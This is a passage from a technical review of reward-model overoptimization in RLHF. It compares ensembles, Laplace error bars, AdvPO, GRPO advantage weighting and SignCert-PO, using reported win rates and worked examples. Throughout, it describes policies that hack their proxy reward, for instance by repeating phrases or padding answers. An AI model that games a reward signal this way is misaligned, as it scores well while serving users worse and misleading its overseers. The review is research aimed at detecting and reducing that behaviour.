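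Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The two constants also suggest which errors an error bar could fix. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of constant size, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score. The noise would make the curve rise more slowly, but the curve would never turn down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the training data, on which the proxy's errors are worse. An uncertainty penalty can help only with these errors, because if the noise were the same size on every response, the penalty would lower every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Averaging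 several reward models can reduce both kinds of error. Fitting α and β with and without a penalty could separate the two effects, but the studies of ensembles and Laplace approximations below compare curves and final scores instead.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the two methods. They looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

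### What the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with current open models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They wanted to know how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly.

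Their theory treats the true reward of each possible response as an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. A comparison reveals something about the two responses in it and nothing about any other. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the most that anyone can do is find the best of those. If p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt and K is the KL divergence allowed, the gain over the initial policy is at most

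σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 1 and no limit on K, raising M from 600 to 300,000 (500 times as much data) increases this ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

In the experiments, the peak score was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A line in log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the data for that proxy don't establish the exact form. The finding that returns diminish steeply is much better supported, because fits in M and √M were far worse. This finding also held when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed a third of them.

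The ceiling applies to any method of using the comparisons, so adding uncertainty estimates cannot raise it. It assumes that responses are independent, whereas real reward models generalize from one response to another. That generalization is useful, but it also leads to errors on unfamiliar responses.

In one step of the proof, Aouad and colleagues let the proxy's score be the exact posterior mean, which is the expected true reward given all the comparisons. The expected true reward of whatever response the policy picks then equals its expected score, no matter how strongly the policy selects for high scores, so a correct posterior mean has no winner's curse and needs no penalty.

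The earlier example of 90 ordinary and ten odd responses shows why. The posterior mean is 0.8 times the score for an ordinary response and −0.9 plus a tenth of the score for an odd one, so even an odd response that scores 5 has a posterior mean of −0.4. Picking the highest posterior mean gives an average true quality of 2.2, compared with 1.7 for subtracting one correct error bar and about 2.1 for subtracting two. But this calculation uses the fact that odd responses average −1, and a real reward model would need that information in advance.

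Linearized Laplace-LoRA does not make this correction, because it leaves the score unchanged. Subtracting the error bar is a rough substitute for lowering the score, which is one reason the right amount to subtract has to be found by trial and error.

### Ensembles of five

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the gold-reward experiment with open models. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

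Each ensemble had five proxies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data, so these were finetune ensembles. Coste and colleagues ran every main comparison with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators. They combined the members' scores in three ways:

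- the mean
- the lowest score (worst-case optimization)
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimization)

Using the ensemble's lowest score protects the policy if at least one member does not score the response too high. Coste and colleagues trained the members with the plain comparison loss, which does not determine the constant that each member adds to all its scores for a prompt. Differences between members' constants may therefore affect both the lowest score and the variance.

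The best-of-n experiment used 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours to generate and score on an A100 GPU. It compared three rules for combining the ensemble's scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and penalizing variance. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three improved the final gold score over the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not.

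The percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. A percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale puts zero, so the win rates are easier to interpret. The win rates, measured with 25% label noise and λ = 0.5, are the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single model's.

| Optimizer and proxy size | Ensemble mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
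|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain came from averaging, and the penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 points. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, only the curve for the mean turned down, but the two methods had almost equal win rates at n = 12,500. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that subtracting the standard deviation improved little on using the mean alone.

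Ensembling helped most with the largest proxy reward models, so averaging does more than make up for weak models. A large model trained for five epochs on noisy labels may memorize some of the wrong ones, and each copy may memorize different ones. Coste and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In reinforcement learning, the penalty added seven or eight points to the win rate. These runs used PPO, the standard algorithm, for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 with the largest proxies. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a KL weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. When Coste and colleagues extended the noisy runs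 to 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty, the ensembles' scores stayed close to their best.

They also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during training. With clean labels, the variance nearly tripled when the policy maximized the mean. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew about 2.5 times. It grew by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The growth under the mean is more informative because it shows the error bars widening as optimization moves the policy away from the training data. The small growth under the penalty was expected, since the policy was trained to keep the variance low. It doesn't show that the remaining errors were small, because the variance doesn't reflect mistakes all five members share.

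The results do not appear to depend on a lucky choice of settings. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three and about as well as ensembles of five, and a range of λ values worked. Ensembling added to the gains from larger proxies and more data, and it still helped with 35% label noise.

Validation loss did not predict which of the five single proxies would overoptimize. Their losses were similar, yet some overoptimized and others did not, and the proxy with the highest loss was among the robust ones. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust, but they compared proxies of different sizes and with different amounts of data. Validation loss may be useful for telling good training recipes from bad ones, but not for predicting which of several seeds will be robust.

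Sample answers show some of what the gold scores don't capture. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model repeated that the airport was a major hub until it reached the length limit. The policy trained with the variance penalty didn't repeat itself, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is actually about 14 miles south of downtown.

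### A Laplace error bar on one small reward model

Yang and colleagues brought Laplace-LoRA into nearly the same experiment in 2024. The policy again had 1.4 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm model again served as the gold standard. The proxy was a LoRA fine-tune of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, with adapters of rank 8. They ranked the responses by one of two penalized scores, with u from Laplace-LoRA:

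r − k·u or r − k·u²

They drew 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts and compared values of k from 1 to 10, with larger values in an appendix.

With the MAP model, the gold score rose and then began to fall at very large n. Both penalties reduced the fall, and the variance penalty perhaps did slightly better at low KL divergence. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the results are presented as curves, without a table of scores or margins of error. The gap in proxy scores between the MAP model and the penalized versions widened as n grew, which Yang and colleagues read as a sign that the reward model's error bars work as intended.

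The widening gap suggests that high-scoring responses tend to have wider error bars, but a penalty helps only if, among these responses, the overrated ones have wider error bars than the good ones. The gap would also widen if the error bar simply rose with the score, and then the penalty might not change the ranking at all. The improvement in gold score is better evidence, because a penalty can't improve the selection without changing the ranking.

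Very large values of k lowered the gold score, especially with the standard-deviation penalty. The variance penalty was more robust, perhaps because squaring a small error bar makes it smaller. With k = 30, raising the error bar from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers a response's penalized score by 6 points under the standard-deviation penalty and by 2.4 under the variance penalty. The same k therefore does not make the two penalties equally strong.

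In a simulation, researchers can choose k by looking at the gold curve, and the best of several curves will look better than the curve for a k chosen in advance. A developer with a real reward model has no gold curve, so they would need human ratings of heavily optimized responses to tune k, and they could use those ratings to choose n instead.

### The ensemble comparison

The first version of the paper, an ICLR workshop poster by Yang and colleagues, covered only single reward models. The later version added ensembles of proxies trained with different seeds. These ensembles clearly outperformed the MAP model, and subtracting Laplace error bars from the ensemble's average improved the gold score further.

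The comparison doesn't test whether Laplace error bars provide information that disagreement among ensemble members does not, because the ensemble baseline used only the mean of its members' scores. The comparison was between a penalized ensemble and an unpenalized one, and Coste and colleagues had already found that accounting for an ensemble's own variance can improve on using its mean alone. The table shows which selection rules each study tested.

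| Selection rule | Coste and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Yes | Yes |
| Single model minus Laplace error bar | No | Yes |
| Ensemble mean | Yes | Yes |
| Ensemble mean minus its own variance | Yes | No |
| Ensemble mean minus Laplace error bars | No | Yes |
| Any of these penalties with uninformative error bars | No | No |

The fourth and fifth rules need to be compared in one experiment, with the same proxies and an equal search over penalty strengths. Their results in the two papers aren't comparable because one paper trained all the proxy's weights and the other trained only adapters. The Laplace paper also doesn't report how many members its ensemble had.

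The formula for the combined error bar also assumes that the members' errors are independent, even though all the members learn from the same labels and so share the uncertainty those labels leave. In the two-feature example, five linear heads fitted to the same 100 comparisons with the same prior would all learn the same weights. Their average would still have an error of 0.20 on a difference of one unit, but the formula would give 0.09. Adapters with different random starts will differ more, but probably not enough to make their errors independent.

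Tuning k can correct for this mistake if the errors are equally correlated on every response, but not if they are more correlated on unfamiliar ones. Either way, the published values of k are misleading. With five members and similar error bars, a variance penalty with k = 10 on the ensemble is only as strong as one with k = 2 on a single model.

Laplace-LoRA appears to help a single small reward model choose among many samples, and it takes much less compute than training an ensemble. It is still unclear whether it adds anything to an ensemble that uses the disagreement among its members. The newer experiment by Aouad and colleagues used far larger models, but it doesn't settle this because it tested neither ensembles nor Laplace error bars.

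The conclusion of the later version claims that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, where Laplace-LoRA reaches the highest gold reward without a KL penalty, but the paper reports no such run. Its only reinforcement learning run used an ordinary proxy without error bars and is the one that ended in repeated phrases about "compliance" and "quality".

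## Reinforcement learning with uncertainty penalties

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses generated by the initial policy. If that policy produces a certain kind of bad answer once in a million samples, 12,500 samples have about a 1% chance of containing one. Reinforcement learning can make that kind of answer common, because each update raises the probability of responses that scored well in the last batch, and the next batch contains more of them.

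Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a policy without an uncertainty penalty and found that its gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. Best-of-n reaches a KL divergence of 8.4 with 12,500 samples and would need more than 10⁴³ samples to reach 100. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much reinforcement learning and best-of-n overoptimize, but a gap this large means that the reward model has to score far less familiar text in reinforcement learning.

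### How a shared error passes through the penalty

With an uncertainty penalty, the training objective becomes

E[r(x, y) − k·u(x, y)] − λ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r − k·u)/λ)

Suppose the scores come from an ensemble, and the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 98% of the time and each of two kinds of bad answer 1% of the time. Ordinary answers have a true quality of 1, a mean score of 1 and an error bar of 0.3. Both kinds of bad answer have a true quality of −1 and a mean score of 3. The ensemble members disagree about the first kind, so its error bar is 2. They all overrate the second kind by about the same amount, so its error bar is only 0.3.

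| λ | k | Ordinary answers | Bad, members disagree | Bad, members agree | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 47% | 26% | 26% | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 63% | 1% | 35% | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2% | 49% | 49% | −0.97 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 97% | −0.94 |

The uncertainty penalty nearly eliminates answers that the ensemble members disagree about, but answers that they all overrate become more common. With the weaker KL penalty, almost all answers are of this second kind, and the uncertainty penalty has almost no benefit. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues' policies learned to write are an example. Coste and colleagues also had to combine their variance penalty with a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization.

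### Embedding distance as the error bar

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, computed an error bar from the reward model's last layer:

u = b√(zᵀM⁻¹z), with M = λI + Σ over all training responses of zzᵀ

Here λ is a regularization constant and b sets the width. The formula resembles the one for a Bayesian last layer, but it uses M, which sums the embeddings of single responses, instead of H, which sums the differences within pairs. Using M mostly removes the uncertain prompt constant that inflates a Bayesian head's error bars, but it also discards information about what the comparisons tested.

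Suppose that in each of 100 training pairs, one response has a first trait and the other lacks it. A second trait appears in both responses of 50 pairs and in neither response of the other 50, so no comparison shows whether annotators like it. Each trait appears in 100 responses. If we ignore correlations between the traits and set b and λ to 1, M gives both traits an error bar of 0.10, while the Bayesian head gives 0.20 for the first and 1 for the second. A policy that learned to put the second trait in every answer would be relying on an untested preference, but the error bar from M would barely increase.

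Zhang, Ton and colleagues did measure the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Their gold reward models had 13 billion parameters, and their proxy reward models and policies had 7 billion. All were LLaMA models, trained on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. To imitate noisy annotators, they sampled labels from the gold model's preference probabilities and then mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty and recorded the policy's responses every ten steps.

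On both datasets, the error bar rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, and on summaries it did not rise steadily as the gap widened. Using five models instead of three did not help. A Gaussian process on the same embeddings also tracked the gap, but on summaries its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed.

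This is direct evidence that an error bar that takes little compute can indicate overoptimization, but weaker evidence for using the error bar as a penalty. The responses came from all stages of training, and anything that grows during training, such as the KL divergence, would also correlate with a growing gap. A penalty has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt at the same stage, and Zhang, Ton and colleagues don't report whether the error bar correlates with the gap among such responses, nor do they give any correlation coefficients.

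The comparison with the ensemble is also uneven. The ensemble's members were less than half the size of the model that supplied the embeddings, and Zhang, Ton and colleagues suggest this is why the ensemble failed. They also trained the members with the plain comparison loss, so some of their disagreement may come from the prompt constants.

### One adversary for the whole batch

Zhang, Ton and colleagues then tried two ways of using the error bar in training. The first subtracts it from each response's score. The second, which they call AdvPO, imagines an adversary who picks the worst reward head that is still plausible given M, but has to use the same head for every response. The result is a penalty on the average embedding:

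E[r] − E[r_ref] − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, and g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as the answers annotators preferred.

This shared penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties. Suppose two responses differ from the reference by +2 and −2 along an untested direction, with an error bar of 2 each. Separate penalties average 2, but the shared penalty is zero because a wrong weight on that direction overrates one response by as much as it underrates the other. If training starts to favour one of them, the average moves and the shared penalty rises above zero. However, a rare bad response in a new direction barely moves the average, so it gets little penalty until the policy produces it often.

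Zhang, Ton and colleagues trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the policies' responses to 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
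|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties vs plain PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| Separate penalties vs penalized 3B ensemble | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 8 / 26 |
| AdvPO vs plain PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

On dialogue, separate penalties beat plain PPO by 67 wins to 54, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in four. On summaries, AdvPO beat plain PPO by 57 points, but most of that lead seems to come from the reference responses. The lead fell to 16 points when PPO also used the references, and AdvPO without references lost to the full version by 57 points.

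The checkpoint selection also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang, Ton and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation data, a score that overoptimization inflates. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising. Applying that rule to plain PPO would have shown whether the uncertainty estimate helps during training or only in deciding when to stop. They fixed the KL weight at 0.05 in these runs and tested neither a larger reward model nor an ensemble without a penalty.

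### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Reinforcement learning keeps the reward model in memory throughout training, so a full ensemble takes up a lot of memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not fit three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models into their PPO runs. They tried two three-member designs that use less memory. In one, three linear heads share a network that is trained with them. In the other, each member has its own head and LoRA adapter.

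Adapters alone did not work well, because the underlying model had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore first trained the whole network on one set of preferences, then the adapters on another. They ran PPO with five random seeds and judged the policies by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of a GPT-3 baseline. Both ensembles beat a single reward model, and the LoRA ensemble did best. It averaged 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 4.20 for the linear-head ensemble, with margins of 0.12 and 0.10.

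These results all use the mean of the members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, with several different weights, made no significant difference. The mean is a fair baseline, but the study measured only the final responses, so its results don't show whether the standard deviation was a poor estimate of error or averaging had left little for it to correct. All runs used a KL weight of 0.02. The ensemble had three members, which may be too few for a useful standard deviation.

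*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of LoRA reward models with a loss term that pushes the adapters apart, then penalizes the policy for disagreement among them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues used this method as one of their baselines, with five adapters of rank 32. They trained one version with the diversity term and one that relied on different seeds to make the adapters differ, and reported the better result on each dataset.

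AdvPO beat the LoRA ensemble by 65.5% to 19.0% on dialogue and by 84% to 16% on summaries. These margins are much larger than AdvPO's margins over plain PPO, which suggests that the LoRA ensemble produced a worse policy than using no penalty. This could have happened if its adapters started from a model that had not learned to predict rewards. The comparison provides little evidence about diversity itself, because it is unclear which of the two versions was reported and nobody measured how similar the members' errors were.

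### Weighting the updates

Many newer training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one. The advantage is the response's score minus the group's average, and standard GRPO also divides this by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the average cancels any constant shared by all of a prompt's scores, so the relevant uncertainty is in the difference between a response's score and the group's average.

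*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes shrinking uncertain advantages instead of subtracting a penalty. It converts the width of each response's interval into a noise variance nᵢ² and uses

advantage = s²/(s² + nᵢ²) · (rᵢ − r̄)/s

where r̄ is the group's average score and s² is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. A wide interval makes the first factor small.

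Its example has four answers to a request for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20 and the group averages 9, so ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for the other three, the formula changes these advantages to about −0.2 and +0.4. Training still encourages the padded answer and discourages the good one, because the weight is never negative and the padded answer's score still counts fully in the group average. Subtracting two standard deviations of the noise from each score before averaging would put the good answer 3 points above the group average and the padded one 1 point below it.

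The formula is still untested in training, because *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports only offline results.

### Could the advantage have the wrong sign?

Ono and colleagues start from the assumption that reward hacking often happens because an advantage has the wrong sign, so that the update reinforces a bad response. They ask how far the weights of the reward head would have to move to flip the sign. For a response with embedding z and a group with average embedding z̄, the answer is

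Δ = |A| / ‖z − z̄‖

where A is the advantage. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. This amounts to moving every advantage towards zero by ε‖z − z̄‖, and past zero if it is small enough.

| Advantage | Distance from group average | Δ | New advantage, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1 | 2 | +1.5 |
| +2 | 6 | 0.33 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | +0.5 |

The second row works like an ordinary uncertainty penalty. The third does the opposite, raising the probability of an unusual response that scored below average. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen fraction of the responses in each batch change sign. The best fraction for their smallest model was 40%.

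Plain distance treats every direction in the embedding as equally uncertain. Ono and colleagues also derive a version with a last-layer Laplace posterior, in which the distance becomes s = √((z − z̄)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z̄)). The probability that the advantage A has the wrong sign is then Φ(−|A|/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an advantage of 2, that probability is 2% if s = 1 and 31% if s = 4. They did not run this version, which needs the reward model's training data.

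The proxy was the same size as the policy. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. BSPO keeps the policy close to responses the initial policy could have produced.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
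|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| GRPO variant, no penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three, penalized | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

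SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, but its lead was wide only on Pythia 1B summaries and the smaller instruction model. The ranking on Pythia 1B summaries held when Gemma, a model from a different family, judged the responses, although SignCert-PO's win rate fell from 60.0% to 43.7%. Ono and colleagues tuned every method by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the results for all the trained policies are somewhat optimistic.

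The penalized ensemble did worse than no penalty on all four summary policies. Its members were smaller than the single proxy, but an ensemble of three full-sized members did no better on Pythia 1B, with 5.9%. The prompt constants may again be responsible, but Ono and colleagues did not test this. The table also has no row for the ensemble's mean, so it can't show whether the averaging or the penalty caused the worse results.

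### How much of the gain comes from the error bar

On Pythia 1B summaries, Ono and colleagues ran a control that most studies of uncertainty penalties lack. They replaced ‖z − z̄‖ with a constant, which gives every response in the group the same error bar. With the constant, the win rate was 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for no weighting. About 85% of the gain therefore did not depend on knowing which responses were unfamiliar. It came from reducing or reversing the updates for responses that scored close to the group's average.

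Stopping early would also have recovered most of the gain. Training without a penalty reached 55.8% at its best point before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO reached 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. The methods differ by 39 points at the end of training but only about six at their best points. A developer without a gold model can't tell when training has reached its best point, so a method that stays near its peak is still useful.

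Ono and colleagues tested the KL baseline more thoroughly than the earlier studies, trying six weights from 0 to 0.2 for the smaller models. On Pythia 1B, the baseline did not match SignCert-PO's peak gold reward at any weight. But SignCert-PO did not remove the need for a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the weight was 0.001.

Giving the reward model more training data can help more than using SignCert-PO. The Pythia 1B proxy in the main results was trained on 116,000 comparisons, one per prompt. With five per prompt, training without any penalty reached 63.3%, more than SignCert-PO achieved with the original data, and SignCert-PO reached 68.0%. With 20 per prompt, where the proxy had begun to overfit, all six SignCert-PO settings did worse than no penalty. Each of these larger-data results comes from a single run.

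### Accuracy as the policy drifts

Ono and colleagues also measured how often during training the reward model ranked pairs of the policy's current responses in the same order as the gold model. The table shows this agreement rate, averaged over training, and the final win rate on summaries for different values of the fraction that sets ε.

| Fraction of signs reversed | Pythia 1B accuracy | Pythia 1B win rate | Qwen 1.5B accuracy | Qwen 1.5B win rate |
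|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 52.9% | 21.0% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.1% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.7% | 53.6% |

Without weighting, the Pythia reward model was little better than chance on the responses it scored. But keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate does not by itself produce a better policy. On Qwen, accuracy rose with every increase in the fraction while the win rate fell. A policy that has moved less may produce more varied responses, which are easier to rank, but it has also had less chance to improve.

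Measuring the reward model's calibration requires both its accuracy and its predicted probabilities, and Ono and colleagues do not report the probabilities. If the Pythia model still gave its preferred response an average probability of 75%, an accuracy of 52.9% would make it overconfident by 22 points.

They also tested whether Δ identifies reliable signs. Before reinforcement learning, responses with a larger Δ were more likely to have the same sign under the gold model. During training, they checked only whether Δ predicted which signs would stay the same when the reward model's weights were randomly changed. That correlation stayed stable, but a sign can stay the same under every such change and still be wrong. For example, if the reward model has a strong learned bias toward long answers, small changes to its weights won't reveal the mistake.

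### Retraining on the new responses

Collecting comparisons of the policy's current responses reduces the uncertainty about responses like them. In the two-feature example, after 100 comparisons of responses one unit apart, the reward difference between the reference and a response nine units more detailed had an error bar of 1.8. Ten new comparisons between responses nine units apart would reduce it to 0.6, if annotators were evenly split on them. The same reduction would take 810 more one-unit comparisons. This calculation assumes that the embedding stays fixed and the reward stays linear in it. If retraining changes the backbone, the developer must recompute H from all the data.

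Off-policy corrected reward modeling, which Ackermann and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses importance weights to refit the reward model as the policy changes. The weights are larger for comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. Ono and colleagues combined it with their own method on Pythia 1B summaries and updated the reward model after every 100,000 samples.

| Method | Reward model fixed | Reward model retrained |
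|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 21.0% | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Retraining alone raised win rates nearly as much as SignCert-PO alone, and combining the two added little to either. The retrained results come from one seed, and the fixed SignCert-PO result varied by two points between seeds, so the 2.3-point gain from the combination could be noise. The experiment measured only win rates, not whether the retrained model was better calibrated.

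Importance weights can make a Bayesian error bar too narrow if the calculation treats them as extra data. Suppose five of 100 comparisons receive a weight of 20 each and the rest receive almost none. With evenly split labels, H is the same as for 100 full comparisons, which gives an error bar of 0.20 on a difference of one unit. With only five comparisons, the error bar should be 0.67. Conformal intervals would also need recalibration during training, using fresh ratings of the policy's current outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* leaves this recalibration to future work.
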